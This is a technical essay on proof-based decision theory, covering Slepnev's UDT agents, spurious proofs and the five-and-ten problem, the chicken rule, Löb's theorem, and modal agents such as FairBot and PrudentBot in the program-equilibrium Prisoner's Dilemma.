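If L is large enough for the search to find the two short proofs about Newcomb's problem, the agent has the theorems "if agent() returns 1, then world() returns 1,000,000" and "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 1,000". It then returns 1 unless the search also finds a theorem with a utility above 1,000,000. The agent can't act on such a theorem. Any theorem it acts on has the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U", and is true because PA is sound. The agent returns A, so world() returns U, and world() never returns more than 1,000,000.

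The agent always receives exactly the highest utility that appears in any theorem it finds. In Newcomb's problem, that utility is at least 1,000,000. If the agent returned 2, world() would return 1,000, so the agent must return 1. The same reasoning shows that two copies of the agent cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since the search finds a utility of 2 for C and 1 for D.

This leaves open whether the search might find several theorems about the action the agent rejects. Suppose it found both "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 1,000" and "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 500". Together they imply that agent() does not return 2. Since a false assumption implies everything, a few more lines would prove "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 5,000,000". The search would find that theorem, and the agent would act on it, return 2 and receive 1,000. PA would then have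 proved a falsehood, that agent() does not return 2. A commenter on Slepnev's post set out this argument step by step and concluded that the two theorems about 1,000,000 and 1,000 are the only ones of their kind.

Because the combined proof also has to fit within L, the argument excludes a second theorem about answer 2 only if that theorem's proof is somewhat shorter than L. A second theorem with a proof close to the limit would do no harm in this problem. If its utility were below 1,000,000, the agent would ignore it. If its utility were higher, the agent would act on it, which would show that PA is unsound.

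Another commenter pointed out that the argument shows that the agent gets 1,000,000, but not that world() would have returned 1,000 if the agent had returned 2. The commenter saw no clear meaning for the latter claim beyond the fact that the search finds the theorem. Finding the theorem is enough for the agent to choose well in this problem. An agent that stops as soon as it has one theorem for each action is less safe, because it may reject the better action because of a spurious proof (a valid proof that an action leads to some utility, valid only because the agent does not take the action).

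### Why the agent does not discover its choice too early

Since agent() halts, the record of its run is a proof of what it returns. If the search found a proof that agent() returns 1, it could then prove that agent() does not return 2. It could use that to prove that returning 2 leads to 5,000,000, and the agent would switch to 2.

The search does not reach the record because the record describes the whole search. It has to include the checking of every string up to L, so with 20 symbols and a limit of 100 it contains more than 10^130 symbols. Raising L does not help, since the record grows exponentially with L. *Some comments*, a forum discussion of length-limited versions of Gödel's and Löb's theorems, uses the same estimate for a program that searches all proofs up to a given length. (Critch (2019) later published a version of Löb's theorem for proof systems with bounded computational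 resources.)

There might still be a much shorter proof of the same fact. One reader of Slepnev's post asked why the agent cannot follow the argument for one-boxing, conclude that it will not return 2, and reach a contradiction. The reader then realized that the argument assumes the agent will find no further theorem with a higher utility. That assumption depends on PA being consistent, which PA cannot prove.

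This answer is nearly right, but Gödel's theorem concerns proofs of every length, and the agent looks only at short ones. For any particular number N, PA can prove that no proof of at most N symbols ends in a contradiction. It could do this by checking them all, but Pudlak shows that there are far shorter proofs, whose length grows no faster than one fixed power of N and no slower than another fixed positive power. So PA's inability to prove its full consistency does not by itself rule out a short proof about a search with a fixed limit.

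The soundness argument does exclude it. Suppose PA had a proof that agent() does not return 2, short enough to leave room for a few more lines within L. Those lines would give a theorem with a utility of 5,000,000, and the search would find it. The agent receives the highest utility in any theorem it finds, so world() would have to return at least 5,000,000. But this world() never returns more than 1,000,000, so any proof that agent() does not return 2 must be nearly as long as L, or longer.

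Without this protection, the agent's decision rule can lead to a contradiction, as an exchange in the thread shows. A commenter wrote the problem as a short list of axioms, including the rule that if one answer implies a higher utility than the other, the agent does not return the other. With this rule, the two Newcomb conditionals imply that the agent does not return 2. But then "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 1,000,000,000" is true, since its "if" clause is false, and the rule now implies that the agent does not return 1 either. The axioms also require the agent to return one of the two, so they contradict each other. A reply concluded that the agent's reasoning about consequences must not use the rule that turns its conclusions into actions. Slepnev's program has access to its own code, but that code responds only to conditionals the search has proved within L, not to every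 true conditional. PA cannot use the rule as the commenter did without first proving which theorems the search will find.

### Replacing the calls by a constant

Commenters on Slepnev's post objected more than once that, instead of proving what happens when agent() returns 1, one could replace every call to agent() with a constant and run the result. One suggested writing a separate program for each action that always returns that action, putting it in the agent's place, and choosing the action whose program scores best. For world programs in which every use of the agent is a visible call to agent(), this gives the same answers as the proof search and is much faster.

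Slepnev admitted that his agent adds "not much" in those cases. He mentioned that it would notice if world() called agent2(), a separate program that provably returns the same value, but wrote that the post's purpose was to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider counterfactuals about itself. The two methods still differ in the agent2() case, because the substitution does not account for the copy, while the search can use a proof in PA that agent2() and agent() return the same value, if the proof is short enough. Suppose agent2() is agent() with its variables renamed, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs agent2(). Renaming variables provably does not change a program's output. Assuming that agent() returns 1, it follows that agent2() returns 1, the opaque box is full and world() returns 1,000,000. The agent takes one box, whereas an agent using the substitution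 would take both.

A further comment gives an extreme case, in which world() calls agent1() and agent2(), while the agent knows its own code only as a third version, agent3(). The world program then doesn't contain the agent at all, and the agent has to infer every connection between its answer and the utility. *Controlling Constant Programs* makes the same point about both UDT and Slepnev's model. In each, the agent controls programs without parameters, so nothing in the program's text marks where the decision goes in.

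An agent cannot always recognise its copies, because no program can decide in general whether two programs return the same value, and the agent cannot use a proof of equivalence longer than L. Both methods also assume that world() depends only on what agent() returns. Slepnev accepted that "all bets are off" if world() inspects the agent's source code or measures its running time, because world() could then single out any given agent and penalise it.

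### Choosing the length limit

Without a limit on its proof search, Slepnev's program would never return anything, even in Newcomb's problem, because it checks every proof before choosing and there are infinitely many. It could instead stop once it had found a theorem for every action, but then it would run forever whenever some action had no theorem.

The agent cannot always calculate a safe limit for its proof search from the length of the statement it wants to prove. Suppose there were a computable function f (one that some program can calculate for every input) such that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. To find out whether a program p halts, one could write down the statement "p halts", calculate f for its length, and check every string up to that length. If one of the strings proved the statement, p would halt, because PA is sound. If none did,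 the statement would have no proof, and p would not halt, because PA proves every true statement of this kind. This procedure would always finish with the right answer, but no procedure can do that for every program, so f cannot exist.

Maimon and Matos (2014) give this argument in *Versions of Gödel’s incompleteness Theorem*. Calude and Staiger prove the result for any consistent proof system that contains enough arithmetic and whose proofs a program can list. For any computable bound, even one that grows exponentially, some provable statements have no proof within it. Calude and Staiger also show that no program can identify exactly which provable statements these are, so a designer cannot screen out the difficult cases in advance.

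The proofs of the conditionals that the agent needs have no computable bound either. A world program may call agent(), then run any program p, and return 10 if p finishes. Slepnev's agent halts, so running it shows which action A it returns. The sentence "if agent() returns A, then world() returns 10" is provable exactly when p halts, so a computable bound on the proofs of such sentences would again decide halting.

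The shortest proofs of provable statements with n symbols have a maximum length, because there are only finitely many such statements. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) obtains a bound on this length from the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given size can run. A program that searches for a proof of a particular statement is only slightly longer than the statement. If it halts, it does so within the Busy Beaver time for its size, and the proof it finds cannot have more symbols than the number of steps it ran. But the Busy Beaver function grows faster than every computable function, so no agent program can use it to set L.

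For any given f, Maimon and Matos also construct a counterexample, the statement that a particular program prints "ok". The program contains its own source code, of length n, and searches all proofs of up to f(n) symbols for a proof of that statement. If it finds one, it halts without printing. Otherwise it prints "ok". If PA is consistent, the search must fail, because tracing a successful search would give a PA proof that the program does not print "ok", contradicting the proof it found. The program therefore prints "ok", and tracing this run gives a PA proof of the statement, but every such proof is longer than f(n) symbols.

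Anyone who accepts that PA is consistent can follow that reasoning in a few sentences, whatever f is. Maimon and Matos note that adding the consistency of PA as an axiom reduces the enormous proof to a short one. Similarly, someone who trusts PA can see within a paragraph that Slepnev's agent takes one box, but PA has no proof of this much shorter than the agent's own limit.

So the designer has to choose L without any rule that guarantees it is large enough. For a particular problem, such as Newcomb's, the designer can write out the proofs by hand and set L accordingly. But Slepnev wanted an agent that would do well in worlds its designer had not seen. Suppose world() returns 5 for answer 1, and for answer 2 carries out a long calculation that ends in 10. If the shortest proof that answer 2 returns 10 is longer than L, the agent returns 1 and gets 5, as it proved it would. Nothing in its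 search indicates that answer 2 was better.

A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed a way to use unfinished proofs in such cases. The agent would look for theorems of the form "if X is true and agent() returns A, then world() returns U", where X is any unproved assumption. It would then estimate each action's value by averaging over these theorems, giving less weight to longer assumptions. Slepnev replied that X could be a very short false statement, which would get a large weight and imply any utility for any action. Another reply pointed to relevant and paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

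## Why can a proof-searching program choose the worse action, and what prevents it?

Slepnev's 2010 agent needs a limit on proof length, and no general rule can supply one. An agent without this limit could search until it has one theorem about each action, then take the action with the highest proven utility. Such an agent can reject the better action because of a valid proof.

### The five-and-ten problem

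The standard example is about as easy as a decision can be. The agent can return 5, which pays 5, or 10, which pays 10:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 5:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The agent has the source code of both programs, and the two correct conditionals follow from the text of world() in a few lines. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains how the agent may still return 5. The agent may first find a proof of "if agent() returns 10, then world() returns 0". It then compares 5 with 0 and returns 5. Since it does not return 10, the "if" clause is false, which makes the theorem true.

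This shows that the situation is consistent. Löb's theorem explains why PA would contain such a proof for the agent to find. PA proves each line below, and □ again means "PA proves that".

1. agent() = 5 → world() = 5. This follows from the text of world().
2. □(agent() = 5 → world() = 5). PA can check the proof of line 1, so it also proves that such a proof exists.
3. (∗) The agent finds the theorem in line 1.
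4. □(agent() = 5) → □(agent() = 5). This is trivial, but it introduces the assumption for the next four lines, that PA proves the agent returns 5.
5. □(agent() = 5) → □(agent() ≠ 10). A program returns only one value.
6. □(agent() = 5) → □(agent() = 10 → world() = 0). A false "if" clause implies anything.
7. (∗) □(agent() = 5) → the agent finds the theorem "agent() = 10 → world() = 0".
8. □(agent() = 5) → agent() = 5. The agent compares 5 with 0 and returns 5.
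9. agent() = 5. Line 8 says "if P is provable, then P", so by Löb's theorem PA proves P.

PA is sound, so the agent returns 5. The derivation never uses the fact that 5 is the smaller payoff. If the two actions were swapped, the same nine lines would prove that the agent returns 10. PA cannot prove both, so at least one of the starred steps must fail in one of the two derivations.

The starred steps go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it", which depends on the order of the search. Line 7 requires PA to prove that any proof of "if agent() returns 10, then world() returns 0" would come before every proof that gives action 10 a different utility. Line 3 requires PA to prove the same kind of fact about action 5. Benson-Tilsen concludes that it is dangerous for an agent to be able to prove these facts about its own search. If the search order were too messy for PA to prove them, the derivation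 would fail, but the agent's designer would also have trouble proving anything good about the agent.

### A valid proof from somebody else

Slepnev had suggested that a realistic agent could take proofs from outside, for instance from books, and only check them. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that checking is not enough. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, and turns the worry into code:

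```
def world():
    if agent(Q()) == 1:
        return 5
    return 10

def agent(P):
    if P is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
         agent(Q()) == a implies world() == u, and
         agent(Q()) != a implies world() <= u:
        return a
    otherwise decide in some other way
```

The program Q() gives the agent a proof P. If P correctly shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The theorem has to mention Q() because a proof is never long enough to contain a statement about its own full text.

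Let X be the sentence "if agent(Q()) returns 1, then world() returns 5, and if it returns anything else, then world() returns at most 5". Let Q() search through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, then return it. Suppose X is provable. Then Q() finds a proof, the agent accepts it and returns 1, and world() returns 5. The first half of X is true, and the second half is true because its "if" clause is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q() therefore halts with a valid proof that 1 is the best action, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

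The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose world() runs a long calculation before returning 10. An ordinary proof about that branch has to cover the whole calculation, while the spurious proof in favour of action 1 is short because it doesn't need to cover the branch at all. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs would then find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent would choose correctly, but still because of the spurious proof.

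This matters for UDT as Dai first described it, because the theory did not specify how its "mathematical intuition" subroutine worked. Such a subroutine could return only valid arguments and still lead the agent to the worse action.

### The chicken rule

One might try to define which conditionals are spurious and discard them. In the discussion under Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), a reader proposed rejecting a conditional if its shortest proof works by disproving the "if" clause or proving the conclusion outright. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a test by changing the proof system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee would then depend on the order in which the system lists its proofs.

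The post itself uses a rule that Slepnev's collaborator Vladimir Nesov had worked out earlier that year, "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The agent program is:

```
def agent():
    for a in actions:
        if PA proves "agent() != a":
            return a
    for a in actions:
        find u such that PA proves "agent() == a implies world() == u"
        if there is none, give up
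    return the action with the highest u
```

The first loop is the chicken rule, named after "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proved that the agent will not take some action, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Since PA is sound, including the rule ensures that no such proof exists, and the rule is never triggered.

This agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because of two lemmas: PA proves that returning 1 leads to 1,000,000 and returning 2 leads to 1,000, and it proves no other utility for either action. If PA also proved that returning 1 leads to 42, it would prove that the agent does not return 1, since world() cannot return both 42 and 1,000,000. The chicken rule would then make the agent return 1, so PA would be unsound. The agent therefore compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1. Similarly, in the five-and-ten problem, PA cannot prove that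 returning 10 leads to 0, because together with the theorem that returning 10 leads to 10, this would prove that the agent does not return 10.

Slepnev first wrote that the extra theorem would make the system inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. He also confirmed in the thread that the proof system cannot prove the second lemma. If PA could prove it, PA could also prove that the agent returns 1, and therefore that it does not return 2.

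The record of the 2010 agent's run is a proof of what it returns, but the record of the 2011 agent's run is not. To get past the first loop, the 2011 agent relies on being told by an oracle that certain sentences have no proof in PA. PA cannot prove this itself, because a proof that even one sentence is unprovable would also prove that PA is consistent. Slepnev describes the oracle as keeping the determinism of the world just out of the formal system's reach. For every action a, PA is therefore consistent with the assumption "agent() returns a", so the agent can now suppose each action without contradiction.

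This agent needs a halting oracle, an imagined device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program halts. In the first loop, the agent queries the oracle once for each action a, to check whether a search for a proof of "agent() != a" would halt. In the second loop, it checks whether a search for a suitable theorem about the action would halt, and runs the search only if it would. With finitely many actions, the agent always halts. The argument about the contrarian program doesn't apply, because the agent queries the oracle only about ordinary proof searches, never about itself. But nobody can build a halting oracle, and world() needs one too, since it calls agent().

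In return, the designer no longer has to pick a length limit, and "best" has a definite meaning. If PA proves a utility for every action, the agent returns the action PA proves to be the best. Otherwise it gives up. A reader suggested assigning a utility of 0 to actions without a theorem. Slepnev agreed that the program would work, but he was uncomfortable calling its result optimal, because worlds where some actions lack a theorem often come from games between non-identical players, for which he had no good solution.

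### Doing without the oracle

In 2012 Slepnev described an agent that uses the chicken rule with neither an oracle nor a fixed limit. It works in three steps:

1. Search for theorems of the form "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u" until there is at least one for every action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found so far. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof that the agent does not return some action a. If there is one, return a.
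3. Otherwise return the action with the highest utility found in step 1.

Suppose that, in the five-and-ten problem, step 1 found a proof that returning 10 leads to 0. A proof must at least state its conclusion, which contains the source code of world(), so L is larger than the length of that code. The correct proof, that returning 10 leads to 10, is only somewhat longer than the code and far shorter than 10^L. Together the two proofs give a short proof that the agent does not return 10. Step 2 would find that proof and return 10, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Step 1 therefore cannot find a proof that returning 10 leads to 0.

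The argument fails if the correct proof is more than exponentially longer than the spurious one, which might happen if one branch of world() contains a very long calculation. Slepnev expected that somebody could construct such a case, but he had not found one. He also noted that the argument depends on how the world program is written and may fail for a different program that returns the same value.

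Whether the agent halts depends on step 1, because steps 2 and 3 always finish. If one action makes world() wait for a program that never finishes, the agent can search forever, even if another action has high utility and a one-line proof. Step 2 takes much more computation than anything in the 2010 agent. With 20 symbols and L equal to 100, the new agent must check about 20^(10^100) strings, compared with about 10^130 for the 2010 agent.

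One reader asked why the second search needs to go so far, and suggested L + 1. A spurious proof may first show that the agent won't take an action, then derive an absurd utility from that. Such a proof contains a shorter proof of the first claim, which a search up to L would find. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice, and said he had chosen a fast-growing function partly for reassurance and partly because it made theorems about the agent easier to prove. The wide margin also rules out a second theorem about the same action whose proof is only slightly longer than the first. If there were one, there would be no good reason to trust either theorem over the other.

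A 2023 proposal, written before its author knew of the chicken rule, is close to the version that needs less computation. The agent considers the actions one at a time and lists proofs in order of length. If it first finds a proof of the action's utility, it records the utility and goes on to the next action. If it first finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes that action. When PA proves a utility for every action, this program halts without an oracle. It also needs PA only to be consistent, not sound, because PA can verify the finished run of an ordinary program. If PA proved that the agent does not return 10 and the agent then returned 10, PA would also prove that it does return 10, and so would be inconsistent.

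The guarantee is weaker, though. If the shortest proof of a utility for some action has n symbols, PA has no proof of n symbols or fewer that the agent will not take that action, so the agent cannot derive an absurd utility from such a proof. It could still reach a wrong theorem by another route if that theorem's proof is shorter than the correct one's, because it would stop searching before finding the correct theorem that contradicts the wrong one. The author suggests searching about 100 symbols further for extra safety. Slepnev's 10^L is an extreme form of the same precaution.

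### Trying the best outcomes first

The proof-based version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein published in 2015 has no chicken rule in its code. It sorts the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action for which it gets a proof:

```
def agent():
    for u in utilities, from highest to lowest:
        for a in actions:
            if PA proves "agent() == a implies world() == u":
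                return a
    return the first action
```

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the program first checks whether either action leads to 3. Neither does, so it looks for a proof that cooperating leads to 2, finds one, and cooperates.

Checking the outcomes from best to worst serves the same purpose as the chicken rule. Suppose PA proves that the agent will not take some action a. PA then also proves that taking a leads to the best outcome on the list, since a false assumption implies anything. The agent therefore stops in its first round and returns either a or another action that PA proves leads to the best outcome. Since PA is sound, the agent can't return a, so it returns the other action and gets the best outcome. In every other case, PA doesn't prove that the agent will avoid any action, so none of the theorems the agent finds follow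 merely from an assumption that PA refutes.

This agent can choose correctly even if PA can prove what it will choose. Suppose it tries action 10 before action 5 in the five-and-ten problem. It first searches for a proof that returning 10 leads to a utility of 10. PA proves this, and also proves that such a proof exists, so PA can prove that the agent returns 10. PA can then derive absurd conditionals about returning 5, but the agent stops before it searches for them.

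The algorithm goes wrong when it evaluates a program other than itself. It takes the texts of an agent program and a world program as separate inputs, so it can be used to find the best action for another agent. Soares and Fallenstein consider three actions, High, Med and Low, with outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and a program that always returns Low. PA easily proves that this program does not return Med. It therefore also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3", and if the algorithm tries Med before High, it names Med as the best action. The same error can arise whenever an action is provably not taken.

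Soares and Fallenstein offered the algorithm as a definition of choosing the best action, but it gives a wrong answer for nearly the simplest possible agent. They find this troubling and doubt whether logical implication is the right way to formalise reasoning about which action is best.

The algorithm is a definition, so it may use an oracle, and with one it halts after at most one query for each outcome-action pair. Without an oracle, it would usually get stuck on its first proof search. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would search forever for a proof that cooperating leads to 3, because none exists. The algorithm also picks its default action whenever PA has no suitable proof for any action. Soares and Fallenstein expect this to happen in worlds that involve chance and in worlds where other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will do.

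### Which search orders are safe

Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly when the order of the search makes an agent choose a worse action. His agent has a halting oracle and finitely many actions. For each action, it goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order, checks whether PA proves that the action leads to that utility, and keeps the first utility for which there is a proof. It then takes the action whose kept utility is highest. He assumes that the world is deterministic and known, that the utility depends only on which action the agent returns, and that PA proves the true utility of every action.

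Under these assumptions, the utility the agent keeps for each action is either the true one or the first one it checks, so its choice depends only on those two numbers. If the agent kept a false utility, PA would have proved two different utilities for the same action, and therefore that the agent does not take that action. PA would then prove every conditional about the action, including the first one on the list.

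For two actions, and leaving ties aside, the theorem comes to this. The agent takes the worse action exactly when the first utility it asks about for the better action is lower than two other numbers: the first utility it asks about for the worse action, and the worse action's true utility. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the possible utilities are 0, 3, 5 and 10:

| First asked about action 5 | First asked about action 10 | Agent returns |
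|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first two rows follow from Löb's theorem. If PA proves that the agent does not return 10, the agent keeps 0 for action 10 and at least 5 for action 5, so it does not return 10. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent does not return 10. In the third row, the same argument applies to action 5. If PA proves that the agent does not return 5, the agent keeps 0 for action 5 and at least 3 for action 10, so it returns 10. It makes the right choice, but one of its reasons is a theorem that returning 5 leads to 0.

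A designer who does not know the true utilities can't count on such luck. Benson-Tilsen concludes that the only kind of order that guarantees the best available result is one in which, for every action, the agent first checks a utility at least as high as any possible one. If there is no highest utility, the designer can use a symbol for infinity. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent will not take some action, the agent would assign infinite utility to that action. It would then take some action with infinite utility assigned to it and, since PA is sound, would have to receive that utility, which is impossible.

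The word "only" is slightly too strong when there is a highest possible utility. Suppose the possible utilities are 0 and 10, and the agent takes action 2 when the actions tie. It can safely ask about 0 first for action 2, as long as it asks about 10 first for action 1. To take action 1 when action 2 is better, it would have to keep a utility below 0 for action 2, which is impossible because 0 is the lowest. To take action 2 when action 1 is better, it would have to keep a utility below 10 for action 1, which is impossible because 10 is the true utility and the first one it asks about. This exception depends on the tie rule and does not affect the main point.

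The theorem compares different search orders for one algorithm with an oracle, so it does not show that every good agent needs the chicken rule. Slepnev's 2010 agent, for example, has neither the rule nor an oracle, and avoids the problem by checking all the short proofs before it decides.

### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. He takes his theorem as a small piece of evidence that such sabotage may be unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs, and as a reason to study agents that don't. For an agent that uses probabilities, the straightforward analogue is to take any action that has probability 0, but this rule has its own difficulties.

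He also doubts whether the rule would survive self-modification, since a UDT agent that could edit its own source code might delete the clause. Someone who trusts PA knows that the clause never takes effect and is therefore harmless. But PA cannot prove this, so an agent that judges the edit only by PA's theorems cannot rule out that the clause will one day make it do something terrible.

People following the rule would run into the same difficulty sooner than a program would. The 2023 proposal applies the rule to everyday decisions, partly as a joke, and recommends listing the acceptable options first. Otherwise, anyone who concludes "I would never scream as loudly as possible in public" would have to do it.

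*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent in the five-and-ten problem that pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. Someone with the agent's brain scans could then show that it will choose 5. The chicken rule prevents PA from proving the agent's choice from its source code alone, but it doesn't protect against this kind of evidence. If the designer extended the rule to cover any convincing evidence, the agent would respond to the scan by choosing 10, and the picture would no longer match the choice.

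Even where the rule works as intended, the suppositions it makes possible can be strange ones. Consider a world in which returning 2 always pays 5, and returning 1 pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not return 1:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 2:
        return 5
    if PA proves "agent() != 1":
        return 0
    return 10
```

The chicken rule makes Slepnev's 2011 agent return 1 if PA proves that it does not return 1. Because PA is sound, no such proof exists, and returning 1 would yield 10. The agent nevertheless returns 2. To see why, let P be the sentence "if agent() returns 1, then world() returns 0", and suppose that PA proves P. If the agent reached the utility comparison, it would find 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and return 2. It could therefore return 1 only because of the chicken rule. But in that case PA proves that the agent does not return 1, so world()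 returns 0. P is true in both cases. This argument can be carried out within PA, so PA proves P by Löb's theorem, and the agent returns 2 and gets 5.

The agent considers what would follow if it returned 1, but PA proves that it returns 1 only if the chicken rule takes effect. Benson-Tilsen's theorem does not cover this case, because the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent returns. The agent cannot tell that anything is wrong, because it has exactly one theorem for each action and has chosen the best one by its own standard.

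In 2013 a reader objected that Slepnev's description also leaves out the order in which the first loop checks the actions. This order can affect the outcome if the agents reason from a false axiom, although the chicken rule otherwise never comes into effect. Suppose two copies of the 2011 agent, Ann and Bob, play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with one copy changed so that Ann checks D first and Bob checks C first. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA leaves the system consistent, but in that system every sentence counts as provable, so the chicken rule comes into effect for both players at once. Ann returns D and Bob returns C, so Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 0.

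Anything PA proves also holds in the extended system. So if PA proves any utility for Ann's defecting, it can only be 3, and for Bob's cooperating it can only be 0. If Ann has a theorem for each of her actions, she defects, since 3 is the highest payoff in the game. Because PA is sound, she gets 3, so Bob must have cooperated. But Bob would cooperate only if his theorem about defecting gave a utility of no more than 0, and defecting always yields at least 1. So Ann cannot have both theorems, and she gives up. Slepnev had claimed cooperation only for identical agents, and changing the order of two checks is enough to prevent it.

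Listing all of PA's theorems and reacting to the first one that rules out an action does not help, because two agents may list the theorems in different orders. A participant in the same discussion suggested dropping the rule. The agent would instead use a stronger oracle to look at all theorems of the form "if agent() returns a, then world() returns at least u", take the action with the highest u, and return an error if there is no highest. This agent also fails, because of Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves that the agent returns an error. Then PA proves that it takes none of the actions, so every action provably leads to at least u for every u, there is no highest, and the agent returns an error. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent returns an error, and the agent does.

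## When can the behaviour of programs that reason about one another be calculated?

Each use of Löb's theorem so far has needed its own argument, found by hand. For one class of programs, a short mechanical calculation replaces these arguments and gives each program's action, even though the programs themselves would need a halting oracle to run. Researchers found this class by studying the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's source code.

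Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the simplest interesting member of the class FairBot:

```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(fairbot) == C":
        return C
    return D
```

No opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent does too, and PA is sound. Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also looks consistent. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". It follows from the programs' code that if B is provable then A is true, and if A is provable then B is true. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so PA proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B". By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

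This argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text, so two FairBots cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues note that even the proof systems can differ. A FairBot that uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent".

### Modal agents

FairBot's action depends only on whether a certain sentence is provable. With □ for "PA proves that", its whole behaviour is:

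FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot).

Barasz and colleagues define a modal agent as one whose behaviour can be described by a formula that may use "and", "or", "not" and □. The formula may mention what the opponent does against the agent and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, but every mention of an action must be inside a □.

This last condition makes the calculation possible. Without it, there could be several consistent outcomes or none, as for the programs that copied or reversed a forecast of their own output. When the actions are inside a □, a theorem of provability logic (the logic of the symbol □) guarantees exactly one solution.

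### Evaluating a formula level by level

We find the solution by filling in a table with one row for each level 0, 1, 2 and so on. At any level, □P is true if P is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so □P is true there for every P. Every action appears inside a □, so each row depends only on the rows above it.

For FairBot against a copy of itself:

| Level | First FairBot cooperates | Second FairBot cooperates |
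|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes |

At level 0 everything counts as provable, so both programs cooperate. At level 1 each program checks whether the other cooperated at level 0, and so on.

DefectBot is a program that always defects. FairBot against DefectBot gives:

| Level | DefectBot cooperates | "DefectBot cooperates" counts as provable | FairBot cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
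| 0 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | no |

The third example is an agent that acts only if PA proves that it will not act:

| Level | "The agent does not act" counts as provable | The agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | no | no |
| 2 | no | no |

The values always settle, and the row they settle on shows what the agents actually do. As the level rises, □P can change from true to false, but it can't change back, because P has already failed at a lower level. If no statement of the form □P changes between two neighbouring rows, none changes later, since each row determines the next. So with b such statements, the table is constant from level b at the latest.

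The earlier rows show what PA can prove about the agents. PA proves exactly those statements about them that are true at every level. Level 0 is the case where PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. PA is in fact consistent, but it cannot rule this case out. PA+1 adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and proves whatever is true from level 1 onwards. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and proves whatever is true from level 2 onwards.

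The first table therefore shows that PA proves the two FairBots cooperate. In the second table, FairBot defects. PA+1 can prove this, but PA can't, because that would amount to proving that some sentence has no proof. In the third table, the agent never acts, and again PA can't prove this. Similarly, the chicken rule never takes effect, but PA can't prove that it never will.

LaVictoire and colleagues describe their agents as consulting an oracle about what is provable, yet they also wrote a Haskell program that efficiently calculates what any two of these agents do. FairBot needs the oracle because it may meet any opponent. But someone who knows that both players are modal agents, and has both formulas, can calculate the result from the table alone.

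### What the tables show about FairBot's successors

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets a payoff of 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

FairBot passes the second test, because it defects against DefectBot from level 1 onwards. Only the first test then matters, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate for the same reason as two FairBots. CooperateBot fails the second test:

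| Level | "CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" counts as provable in PA+1 | PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no |

PA+1 ignores level 0, so the false statement first makes the test fail at level 2. PrudentBot defects and gets 3. If both tests used PA, FairBot would fail the second one from level 1 onwards, because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. That version of PrudentBot would also defect against itself.

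The test against a third party is necessary. Suppose a modal agent considers only what its opponent does against it, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. Then it cooperates at every level, so FairBot does too. FairBot's column is therefore identical to CooperateBot's, and since the agent has no other information, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

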